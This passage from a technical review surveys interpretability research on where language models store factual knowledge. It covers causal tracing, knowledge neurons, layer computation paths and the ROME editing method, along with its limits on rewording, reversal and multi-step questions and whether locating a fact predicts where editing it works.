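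The researchers trust the third test more, because information can get around one blocked attention layer by other routes, and they infer that Qwen models store many facts in early attention. But early attention also combines the parts of a name, and if it can't combine "Space" with "Needle", the MLP layers have nothing to look up. Attention would then be necessary even if it stored no facts, which explains the result just as well. Meng and colleagues had considered both explanations for GPT-J, where early attention is more prominent than in GPT-2 XL. They noted that GPT-J has fewer layers and may have to combine the name within one or two of them.

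### Knowledge neurons

Causal tracing works with whole layers, but Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to narrow a fact down to individual neurons in the MLP layers. They studied BERT, which fills in blanks and, unlike GPT-2, can use the words on both sides of the blank. The version they used has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each.

They gave each neuron a score for its contribution to the right answer:

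Attr(w) = w̄ · ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and P is the probability of the right answer. The formula adds up the changes in P as the activation rises from zero to w̄. For a single neuron, the total is P at w̄ minus P at zero. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

A neuron that scores highly on one prompt might contribute something other than the fact, such as grammar. To filter out such neurons, the researchers worded each fact in several ways and kept only the neurons that scored highly for most wordings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The number is small partly because they adjusted the filter for each relation until the average fell between two and five.

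Switching the neurons off lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Switching off neurons chosen only for their high activation lowered the probability by just 1.5%. Two facts with different relations shared almost no neurons. The researchers also tried to change facts by rewriting the values attached to these neurons. The new answer came first 34.4% of the time, compared with 0% when they used randomly chosen neurons.

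They then collected sentences from the web to see what activates the neurons. After the answer was blanked out, the neurons activated much more on sentences that had contained both the subject and the answer than on sentences that had contained only the subject. For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, a sentence calling it the capital scored 5.77, and one calling it an iconic destination in Ireland scored 1.27. This suggests that the neurons respond to the particular relation, not just to Ireland.

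### Facts or patterns of words?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argue that such neurons store word patterns, which they don't count as knowledge. They applied the same search to English grammar, using sentences like "Carl cures those horses", where BERT has to choose between "those" and "that". The search found one neuron for "these" and "those" with every noun they tested. It never found that neuron for "this" or "that", and in most of those cases it found a different one. These grammar neurons were about as concentrated as the neurons for facts and lay in the same upper layers.

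When Niu and colleagues switched off the plural neuron, other plural words such as "two" and "several" also became less likely, although the search for the neuron had not used them. So did "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but appears more often with plural ones. The neuron seems to reflect how often words occur together, which only roughly matches the grammatical rule. Switching neurons off rarely changed BERT's choice. Even in the grammar test where it had the most effect, it reversed only 5.2% of choices. Niu and colleagues conclude that the rest of the model determines the final choice.

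Finding neurons for grammar doesn't show that the neurons for facts represent something other than facts, since a model has to store grammar somewhere too. The result for "scattered" is a bigger problem for the claim that these neurons represent facts, because they might follow word frequencies in the same way. The web test doesn't rule this out, because the sentences that most activated the neurons for Dublin contained the word "capital". The neurons could be responding to that word near "Ireland" without representing the relation between a country and its capital.

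A neuron that represents the fact itself should matter however we phrase the question. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-2 and two Llama models in *Knowledge Localization*. They ran the search separately for each wording of a fact, then calculated a consistency score by dividing the number of neurons found for more than one wording by the total number of distinct neurons found. For example, if three wordings lead to neurons 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 4 and 5, only neuron 2 recurs, so the score is 1/5.

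In Llama 3 8B, three different search methods all classed the same 77% of facts as inconsistent. The figure was 42% for GPT-2. Both figures depend on the cutoff the researchers chose, and a different cutoff gave 70% for Llama 3. Even the facts they classed as consistent in Llama 3 had average scores below 0.2. Dai and colleagues had kept only neurons that most wordings shared, so their procedure discarded the variation that Chen and colleagues measured.

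Chen and colleagues also tried to erase facts by setting the weights of these neurons to zero. In Llama 3, erasing an inconsistent fact using the neurons for one wording hardly carried over to other wordings, scoring 0.04 out of 1, compared with 0.30 for consistent facts. Using the neurons for all the wordings raised the score to 0.40 but also damaged the model much more. Its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by 105%. Chen and colleagues infer that many of these neurons belong to a question rather than a fact, and that attention selects the neurons that suit the question.

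This is strong evidence against the idea that each fact has its own few neurons, but weaker evidence against the hypothesis of Meng and colleagues. Dai and colleagues examined neurons at the blank, where the model has already combined the subject with the wording of the question. Meng and colleagues looked at the last token of the subject, before the model has processed anything that follows it. A model could have one entry for the Eiffel Tower at "Tower" and still use different neurons at the end of each question about it. The difference in position may also help explain why Dai and colleagues found the important neurons in the top layers, while Meng and colleagues found the important layers in the middle.

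Niu and colleagues have a separate objection to causal tracing. When they traced grammatical choices in GPT-2 XL, they could not distinguish the early site at the subject from the late site at the end of the prompt. They report that many individual traces of facts don't show the distinction either. The pattern Meng and colleagues describe is an average over 1,000 facts and need not hold for each one.

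### Several paths to the same answer

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers that have to process a subject before the model can answer. They call such a set of layers a minimal computation path because removing any layer from it breaks the computation. A fact can therefore have several minimal paths of different lengths.

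Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". To find out by which layer the vectors for "Angela Merkel" are ready, they first copy the vectors from one layer into all the higher layers, so that those layers can't develop them further, and check whether the model still answers "German". The earliest layer that passes this test, layer 9 in the example, sets the limit for the path.

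They then look for layers below the limit that aren't needed for the answer. They use a second prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. The layers on the path process Merkel's vectors, and each skipped layer receives the corresponding vectors for Gates. If the model still answers "German", the skipped layers weren't needed to process Merkel's vectors. The search starts from Merkel's starting vectors and skips as many layers as it can. Jumping straight to layer 5 made the model answer "English", but jumping to layer 4 worked, as did jumping from there to layer 8. The search continues until the vectors are sufficient for the answer.

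To look for an alternative path, the researchers repeated the search without the limit, so that the path could end anywhere in the network. They used 2,000 facts for each of two models, and their averages count the starting vectors as one step:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average length of the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average layer where it ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
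| Main paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where it ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The main paths end early in the network and usually involve several layers, which is consistent with the finding that restoring a single MLP layer had very little effect in GPT-2 XL. The word "non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes Qwen better than Llama, where two thirds of the main paths skip no layers.

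Hochman and colleagues also tested what the vectors at the end of a main path contribute. When they replaced these vectors and all later ones for the subject with those for a different subject, the model failed more than 99% of the time, so the finished vectors are necessary. When they supplied the finished vectors to all the higher layers but used the other subject's vectors everywhere below, Llama still failed for 44.5% of facts and Qwen for 56%, so the finished vectors are often not enough. In these cases, the model also needs to pass information from earlier stages of the path to later words in the prompt, so no single layer's vectors contain everything it uses.

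Hochman and colleagues interpret their results as showing that models store facts across many layers, with considerable redundancy. The experiments show this spread and redundancy more clearly in processing than in storage. They acknowledge that a layer on a path may retrieve part of the answer from its weights, prepare the subject's vector for retrieval, or convert the result into a readable form. An alternative path also need not involve a second copy of the fact, since two sets of layers might each be able to retrieve the same stored information.

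The search finds alternative paths by forcing the model to skip layers that it would normally use, and Hochman and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the deeper layers do this work in an ordinary run or whether the paths are leftovers from training. The method also affects where the alternative paths end. When the skipped layers received earlier vectors for the same subject instead of vectors for a different one, the average end point in Llama moved from about layer 14 to layer 18, although the paths stayed about the same length. The search probably misses many paths because it doesn't try every combination of layers. For about a third of facts, the researchers could build another working path by joining the beginning of the main one to the end of the alternative.

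If several sets of layers can produce the same answer, finding one of them doesn't show that the fact is stored only there. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this may be why the layers that causal tracing identifies are often not the best ones to edit, since an edit may succeed by changing a necessary step in the computation, wherever the model stores the fact.

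## How a stored fact is rewritten

Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test their hypothesis that middle MLP layers store facts. If such a layer works as a key-value memory, changing the value paired with the Space Needle's key should change where the model places the Space Needle without changing other facts. ROME calculates this change without retraining the model. They present it as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to keep models up to date, but many later editing methods build on it.

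### The algorithm

Suppose a model links the subject s and relation r to the object o, and we want it to give a new object o\* instead, such as Paris as the location of the Space Needle. ROME changes only W, the second weight matrix of one middle MLP layer. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to help choose the layer.

ROME starts by finding the key k\*, which represents the subject. It runs the model on texts that end with the subject's name and records the activity of the layer's neurons at the last token of the name. The words before the name affect this activity slightly, so ROME averages over N texts, each with a different random opening xⱼ:

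k\* = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

Here k(xⱼ + s) is the recorded activity for one text. In practice, ROME uses 50 openings of 2 to 10 tokens each.

It then looks for a value v\* that makes the model give the new object. ROME replaces the layer's output at the last token of the name with a trial vector z, lets the model continue a prompt p such as "The Space Needle is located in", and calculates a penalty:

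L(z) = (1/N) Σⱼ −log P_z(o\* | xⱼ + p) + D_KL(P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′))

P_z is the model's probability with z in place, and P is its normal probability. The first term is small when "Paris" has a high probability under P_z. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much z changes the model's predictions after the text p′, "Space Needle is a". It discourages vectors that would make the model lose information about what kind of thing the Space Needle is. At this stage, ROME leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts only z, step by step, to make the penalty as small as possible. The result is v\*.

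Finally, ROME inserts the new pair into the matrix:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Ŵ is the edited matrix, and v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the output we want for the key k\* and the output W gives now. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. Nobody has a list of these keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the layer's activity on a sample of Wikipedia text. The change to W is called "rank-one" because it is a column multiplied by a row, which makes all its rows multiples of a single row. Among all matrices that return exactly v\* for k\*, Ŵ has the smallest total squared error on the other stored pairs.

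### The edit on a small matrix

The matrix W = baᵀ + dcᵀ links Daphne Barrington (a) to her film (b) and Uriah Hawthorne (c) to his composition (d). Suppose we want to credit Barrington with the composition instead of the film. The key is a and the new value is d. If C is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, then C⁻¹a = a and the formula gives

Λ = (d − Wa) / (aᵀa) = d − b

Ŵ = baᵀ + dcᵀ + (d − b)aᵀ = daᵀ + dcᵀ

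```
    | 0  0  0  0 |
Ŵ = | 0  0  0  0 |
    | 0  0  0  0 |
    | 1  0  1  0 |
```

The new matrix retrieves the composition for both people:

Ŵa = d(aᵀa) + d(cᵀa) = d × 1 + d × 0 = d

Ŵc = d(aᵀc) + d(cᵀc) = d × 0 + d × 1 = d

Hawthorne's output is still d after the edit, because the edit added (d − b)aᵀ, which has no effect on vectors perpendicular to a, such as Hawthorne's.

C matters when keys overlap. Suppose Hawthorne's key is c′ = 0.6a + 0.8c. With C as the identity, the edit would add 0.6Λ to his output. If we calculate C from the two keys a and c′, working only in the plane that contains them, C⁻¹a is a − 0.75c. Its dot product with c′ is 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, so the edit again does not change Hawthorne's output. When there are more keys than dimensions, the edit usually still changes some other outputs.

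### The CounterFact tests

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements that the model initially considers less likely than the true ones. After each edit, they calculated three scores:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one on the original prompt.
- The paraphrase score makes the same comparison on reworded prompts.
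- The neighbourhood score uses prompts about similar subjects for which the old object is correct, and counts how often the model still prefers it.

They compared ROME with other methods on 7,500 of these edits in GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
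| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary training changed the answers for many neighbouring subjects too. Limiting the weight changes prevented most of this damage, but then the edit often failed on reworded prompts. ROME largely avoided both problems. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he "was known for inventing the first vaccine". It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy.

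The paraphrase score is evidence against a pure string association, because ROME calculates the new value using one wording of the fact, yet the change carries over to other wordings. This makes sense because the edited link starts from the model's internal state at the end of the subject's name, not from a complete sentence.

That state could still depend on the name rather than the person. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* by asking about edited subjects under other names, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for the musician Prince. Accuracy was at least 86.8% for every method and model they tried. But *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Thibodeau that ROME's edits may not carry over to synonymous terms.

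The paraphrase score also doesn't show that the edit changed only the intended relation. CounterFact's neighbourhood test covers other subjects, but not other facts about the same subject. Cohen and colleagues tested those, using facts the model had right before the edit, such as who Prince's mother was after an edit to his siblings. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, only 37.6% of the answers were still correct. ROME replaces the layer's output for the subject regardless of the question, and its penalty protects only the continuation of "Prince is a".

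Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, suspect that edits often create a shortcut from the subject to the new object that bypasses the words between them. They edited models to change the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, then prompted them with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The edited models still tended to answer "English". All nine editing methods they tested failed such negated prompts on all four datasets. Even when the edit stated that her mother tongue is not English, the models answered "English" to the prompt without "not".

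Some of this may reflect a general weakness with negation, if unedited models also tend to continue "is not" with "French". But the edited models were also much worse at judging whether the new statement was true or false than at completing it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the objective, which rewards the model for producing "English" after one prompt and gives it no examples of when not to. ROME's penalty fits this description.

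### When the model has to write the answer

CounterFact's scores compare the probabilities of the new and old answers, so an edit can count as a success even if the model would write something else. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports results for MEND, a method that trains a separate network to calculate weight changes. After 1,000 edits, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 51.5% of cases, but the model wrote the new answer without also writing the old one in only 1.8%.

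ROME does better, but its scores also fall under realistic conditions. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used editing methods to correct questions that models had answered wrongly. They then compared the field's usual test with one in which the model received ordinary instructions and wrote its answer freely, and another language model marked it. These are the results for a refined version of ROME:

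| Model | Original question, usual test | Original question, realistic test | Reworded question, usual test | Reworded question, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95.5% | 58.5% | 74.4% | 41.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.5% | 55.5% | 73.5% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.7% | 69.1% | 86.5% | 57.0% |

The usual test helps the model in two ways. It supplies the correct earlier tokens as the model produces its answer (teacher forcing), so one mistake can't lead to others. It also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides any errors that come after it. In a separate test without instructions, Llama 3 was right 95.4% of the time after ROME edits when the researchers cut the output off, but only 47.8% when they let it stop by itself. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false or irrelevant.

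These failures are serious for someone who wants to use an edited model, but they are weaker evidence that the edit failed to store the fact, because the model did produce the answer first. The results for rewording cast more doubt on the 96.4 on CounterFact. In the realistic test, ROME's success on CounterFact's reworded prompts was only 42% to 49% across the three models. The results aren't directly comparable, since Meng and colleagues used a different model and a looser measure. ROME's successes in GPT-2 XL also weren't mostly narrow, as the new object led the old one by an average of 62.7 percentage points on reworded prompts.

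Repeated editing causes much more damage. After 1,000 successive ROME edits, all three models answered only about 0.1% of the edited questions correctly in the realistic test and lost nearly all of the unrelated facts that Yang and colleagues checked. MEMIT, ROME's successor, can insert many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. It also collapsed when Yang and colleagues made the edits one at a time. It worked best when they inserted all 1,000 together, but no method they tested this way reached 30% accuracy.

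### Edits work in one direction

Meng and colleagues point out that ROME's edits are directional. An edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change the answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit. The small matrix works the same way. After the edit, Ŵa = d, but Ŵd = 0, so looking up the composition doesn't return Daphne Barrington. For that, we would have to add a second pair, with d as the key and a as the value.

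In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested whether several models could recall an edited fact in both directions. In one example, the edit makes Paris the capital of England. The forward query asks which country Paris is the capital of, and the reverse query asks for the capital of England. They also tested IKE, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt with worked examples.

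| Method | GPT-2 XL, forward | GPT-2 XL, reverse | Llama 3 8B, forward | Llama 3 8B, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0% | 3.6% | 98.7% | 0.2% |
| MEMIT | 72.6% | 0.3% | 97.7% | 0.2% |
| IKE | 92.5% | 38.1% | 98.0% | 51.8% |

This test is demanding because the researchers kept only edits for which the original model could already give the competing answer, in this case London. In Llama 3, most methods also failed a weaker test, which is whether the edit made the new answer, such as Paris for the capital of England, any more likely than before. They left its probability unchanged or even lowered it.

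ROME did better on yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the capital of England Paris?", with 31.9% correct in GPT-2 XL and 34.9% in Llama 3. This may be because the question contains "Paris", which activates the edited key, so the model doesn't have to retrieve Paris from England.

Later editing methods share this limitation. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that they refine ROME's update but still read a representation of the subject from the earlier text and predict the object that follows. An edit that survives rewording but fails in reverse looks more like a one-way link between representations than an association between strings.

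### Consequences that don't follow

Changing one fact in a model should also change its answers to related questions. Cohen and colleagues call these changes ripple effects. In one example, they added Nicholas Carminowe as a brother of Prince. The model should then name Prince as a sibling of Carminowe, and should include Carminowe when asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. It should still list Prince's sister Tyka Nelson.

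The tests covered only edits that had succeeded on the original fact, and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Average accuracy still ranged from 38% to 66% across the editing methods and models. ROME on GPT-2 XL scored 26.5% on logical consequences, such as the reversed sibling relation, and about 38% on questions that combined the new fact with another one. Accuracy on logical consequences was especially low for well-known subjects, perhaps because more facts depend on those subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, it was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

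Editing one fact can disturb related facts without correcting them. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 cases in which a ROME edit to a Llama model failed to spread to related facts, and found that the model gave its old answer in only 20.5% of them. In the rest, it avoided answering or gave a different wrong answer.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of facts. One question is which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters in. The original answer is Emeryville, because the film's creator is Andrew Stanton and his employer, Pixar, is based there. One edit makes James Watt the creator, and another moves his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the answer should become Beijing.

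Before editing, GPT-J correctly answered 40.5% of questions that required combining several facts. After ROME edits, it answered only 7.4%, although it could still recall every separate fact in 84.6% of the chains. The comparison slightly favors the unedited model, because training text may have stated some of the original answers directly, while the new answers had to come from combining facts. Prompting the edited model to reason step by step raised its score to 19.9%. Writing out the intermediate answers evidently helped it use facts that it couldn't combine internally.

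*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 61.5% of questions about the edited facts themselves but only 12.5% of questions that required several steps.

ROME writes a fact into one layer, and He and colleagues argue that this is part of the problem. After an edit that moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, a model asked which country contains the world's tallest building must first work out that the building is the Burj Khalifa. If it does so only after the edited layer, it can't use the new location. An edit that changes which building is the tallest must instead take effect early enough for the model to look up that building's country in a later layer.

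Their results with GPT-J fit this explanation. When they edited layer 5, the model answered 28.3% of two-step questions if the edited fact came first in the chain, but 3.9% if it came second. When they edited layer 20, the figures were 3.3% and 10.0%. The average was 16.1% when they edited only layer 5 and 31.6% when they wrote the same fact into six layers. The six-layer edit also badly damaged the model. Its neighbourhood score on CounterFact fell from 76.3 to 17.0, and its writing became much more repetitive.

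### Is the editing method at fault?

These failures show what ROME adds to a model, and ordinary training may add something different. ROME optimizes one answer to one prompt, while training text about a real change would also mention many of its consequences. Zhong and colleagues conclude that current methods hard-code new facts through local changes to the weights and don't integrate them with the rest of what the model has learned.

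The same models do better when they receive the new fact in another way, which is one reason to blame the editing method. Cohen and colleagues put the fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points in the Llama model and by more than 10 in GPT-NeoX. Zhong and colleagues kept the edited facts in an external list and had the model break each question into steps and check its answers against the list. GPT-J then answered 38.9% of the questions correctly, about twice its score with ROME and step-by-step reasoning. These results show that the models can reason with the new facts, but only when the facts are in context.

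Zhao and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because their method changes the weights. They found that multi-step questions use components in the middle and later layers that are inactive when the model recalls a single fact. Their method finds the components involved in a chain and trains small changes to those components only. With the edited fact as its only training example, it raised GPT-2 XL's multi-step accuracy to 49.0%, compared with 12.5% for ROME. The comparison somewhat favours their method, which uses the other facts in the chain to find the components and so has information about the coming question that ROME lacks.

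An edit can also destroy connections that training had created. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 2,048 invented entities arranged in three different circles. The training text described how many places clockwise or anticlockwise one entity stood from another. For some relations, the model saw one direction stated directly and the opposite direction only as part of longer chains. It still inferred the missing direct statements with 94% to 99% accuracy, depending on the circle.

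The researchers then used ROME to correct facts that the model had got wrong, and accuracy on these inferences fell by about 22 percentage points. Edits that inserted false facts lowered it by about 75 points when the new answer was far from the old one on the circle. The edits also distorted maps of the model's internal vectors, which had reflected the circles. Accuracy on facts the model had seen directly fell by similar amounts, so the damage looks general rather than specific to inference. Even so, poor inference after an edit doesn't mean the original model had stored each fact in isolation.

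It isn't always clear what an edited model should infer, either. Nishi and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes Reggie Miller the most valuable player of the 1998 NBA season instead of Michael Jordan. The model could conclude that Jordan's team, the Chicago Bulls, never reached the finals, or that Miller played for the Bulls. People who accepted the false claim might also disagree about what else to change. Some ripple effects are less ambiguous, since anyone who accepts that Carminowe is Prince's brother has to accept that Prince is Carminowe's brother.

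The success of an edit depends on the model as well as the editing method. *COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) tests edits with 11,924 questions that are more complex. On these, the external-list method of Zhong and colleagues scored 39.5% with GPT-4o mini and 3.8% with the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) links consistent edits to an algebraic structure in the model's representations. If that is right, the same edit could change related facts in one model but not in another because of how each learned its facts. The editing method can't fully explain failures on reverse queries, because models also fail them after ordinary training on a fact in one direction.

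## Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

It seems natural to edit a fact where the model stores it, and ROME rests on this assumption. Meng and colleagues traced facts in GPT-2 XL to the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, then edited one of those layers. Researchers also make the reverse inference, taking a successful edit as confirmation that the edited layer stores the fact.

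Meng and colleagues tested whether the best place to edit a fact matches where it was located by applying ROME at many combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject. At that token, edits to the middle layers carried over best to new wordings, with a peak at layer 18 of 48, and did the least harm to facts about similar subjects. Edits at earlier or later tokens did badly on at least one of these measures.

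These results are averages over many facts, so they may not hold for individual facts. Suppose one fact traces to layer 4 and another to layer 8, but both are easiest to edit at layer 6. The traces average to layer 6, even though neither fact traces there. To find out whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it, we have to compare the layer each fact traces to with the layer where that fact is easiest to edit.

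### The comparison in GPT-J

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the results of tracing and editing facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They took 652 facts from CounterFact that the model completed correctly, traced each one, and used ROME to edit it at nine layers, from the first to the last.

This gave them two numbers for each fact at each of these layers. The tracing effect was the share of the noise's damage that they could repair by restoring five neighbouring MLP layers. The rewrite score was the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise:

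rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 2% to 51%, for example, the score is 0.49 / 0.98, or 0.5.

If locating a fact shows where to edit it, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer should be the easiest to edit there. Hase and colleagues found no such pattern. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

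They also calculated R², the share of the variation in rewrite scores that a given factor can explain:

| Factor | R² |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once we know which layer ROME edited, the tracing effect explains only another 0.1% of the variation.

ROME and MEMIT usually edit GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9. Many of the traces peaked outside this range, in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The exact peaks depend partly on how many layers the researchers restore at once, but the overall result was nearly the same with ten layers as with five.

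### How much there was to predict

The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. When almost every edit succeeds, no measurement can do much to predict which ones will, so a correlation near zero would be unsurprising even if tracing located every fact perfectly. The 0.947 for the choice of layer probably reflects little more than the difference between the last layer and the others.

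This weakens the statistics but doesn't support the assumption that locating a fact shows where to edit it, because the edits succeeded even at layers where tracing found little. Hase and colleagues also used measures that left more room for differences. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation in how well ROME's edits carried over to new wordings, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%.

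Hase and colleagues also looked separately at 74 facts with concentrated traces, where at most three other layers reached half of the peak effect. This tested another possible defence, that models spread most facts over so many layers that any edit hits part of the store. For these 74 facts, tracing raised R² from 0.927 to 0.929. Results were similar with GPT-2 XL, a different set of questions, and a different way of locating facts, which sets a layer's output to zero. Measuring the tracing effect only at the subject's last token, where ROME makes its edits, didn't produce a positive correlation at any layer either.

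The experiments used short English prompts and models with at most 6 billion weights, and Hase and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently.

### Five editing problems

Where a model stores a true fact may matter little for inserting a false one, but it might matter more for erasing or strengthening the true fact. Hase and colleagues therefore compared five editing problems, some designed to resemble causal tracing more closely. One of their examples is the Autonomous University of Madrid, which GPT-J correctly places in Spain.

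| Problem | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Make the model answer "Spain" even though noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

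They tried four methods on each problem: ROME, MEMIT, and ordinary training, with a limit on weight changes, of either one layer or five. The last column shows how many percentage points of variation tracing explained beyond the choice of layer, for the method where this figure was largest.

Fact Forcing came closest to showing a link between tracing and editing, but only with ordinary training. When training changed five layers, the choice of layer alone explained 63.4% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 66.6%. With ROME, adding them raised the share explained by only 0.3 percentage points.

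Hase and colleagues worked out the reason by elimination. It made little difference which answer the edit aimed for, or whether the edit made an answer more or less probable. The remaining explanation is the noise, which Fact Forcing and causal tracing both use. Fact Forcing has little practical use, though, and even with this method the choice of layer mattered far more than the causal tracing result.

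Fact Erasure methods change weights until "Spain" becomes less probable. A change can do this by adding a signal against "Spain" while leaving the stored association alone. This makes the result for Fact Erasure less strange than it may seem if erasure is compared to deleting a file, which requires knowing where the file is.

### What tracing did get right

Hase and colleagues see some value in causal tracing. It drew attention to the MLP layers at the subject's last token, and ROME works better at that token than at others. They add that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence for the choice of token too. Tracing was less decisive about the type of layer, because attention layers can also show large effects. Only editing experiments showed that MLP layers were the better choice. When Meng and colleagues edited attention in the late layers instead, the model merely repeated the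 new statement.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that edits to two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, were also most effective at the subject's last token. These models start with a row of blanks after the prompt and fill them in over several steps, using the words on both sides of each blank. Tracing facts in them again pointed to early and middle MLP layers at that token, although the effects were weaker and more spread out than in comparable ordinary models.

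Park and Jo then applied a four-layer edit at different positions in each model and compared its success at each position with the tracing effect there. The rank correlation, which measures how similarly the two results order the positions, was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Inaccurate tracing is unlikely to explain the low correlation, since two other ways of locating facts agreed almost perfectly with tracing in Dream. The tracing effect faded after the early and middle layers, while edits worked across a much wider range of layers.

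The 0.98 figure doesn't contradict the GPT-J results, because it compares averages for each position, not individual facts. Park and Jo also used different sets of facts for tracing and editing. The LLaDA result is therefore the same kind of match that Meng and colleagues found, and the Dream result shows that even this match can fail. The best token to edit can also differ from the one with the largest tracing effects. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, tracing effects were largest at the subject's first token, but edits succeeded 91% of the time at the last token and 62% at the first. Park and Jo chose their layers by trying out edits, which is the safer method if the only goal is a successful edit.

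### Why edits work away from the trace

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. The layers' outputs add up, so a large enough addition can change the answer without removing anything. Suppose five layers each add 2 points to the score for "Seattle", for a total of 10. An edit that adds 12 points to "Paris" changes the answer, even if it is made in a different layer. ROME is well suited to this because it can make the new value strong enough to outweigh the other layers' contributions.

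Hase and colleagues summarise their idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to the conjecture of Meng and colleagues that any middle layer could store any fact. If that conjecture is true, an edit at layer 6 should work even on a fact that the model stores at layer 9, so its success can't show which layer held the fact before. But Hase and colleagues see a difficulty with their suggestion. Later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and arbitrarily rearranging a transformer's layers does great damage, so it should matter where information enters.

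Another explanation is Hochman and colleagues' suggestion that a successful edit changes a necessary step in the computation, wherever the fact is located. They haven't tested this with edits. One test would be to edit the same fact at layers on its computation path and at layers the path skips.

Their explanation does not easily account for the wide range of layers where ROME works. In Llama 3.1 8B, the main paths ended before layer 5 on average, yet ROME succeeded at layer 25 of GPT-J. The models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but many of these successful edits probably come after the last necessary step in processing the subject, which overriding explains more easily.

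### Suppressing the old fact

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that ROME and MEMIT write an unusually strong signal into the residual stream, and that attention in later layers relies too heavily on it. On this account, the model outputs the new answer because the signal keeps the old fact from reaching the output, although the old fact remains in the model.

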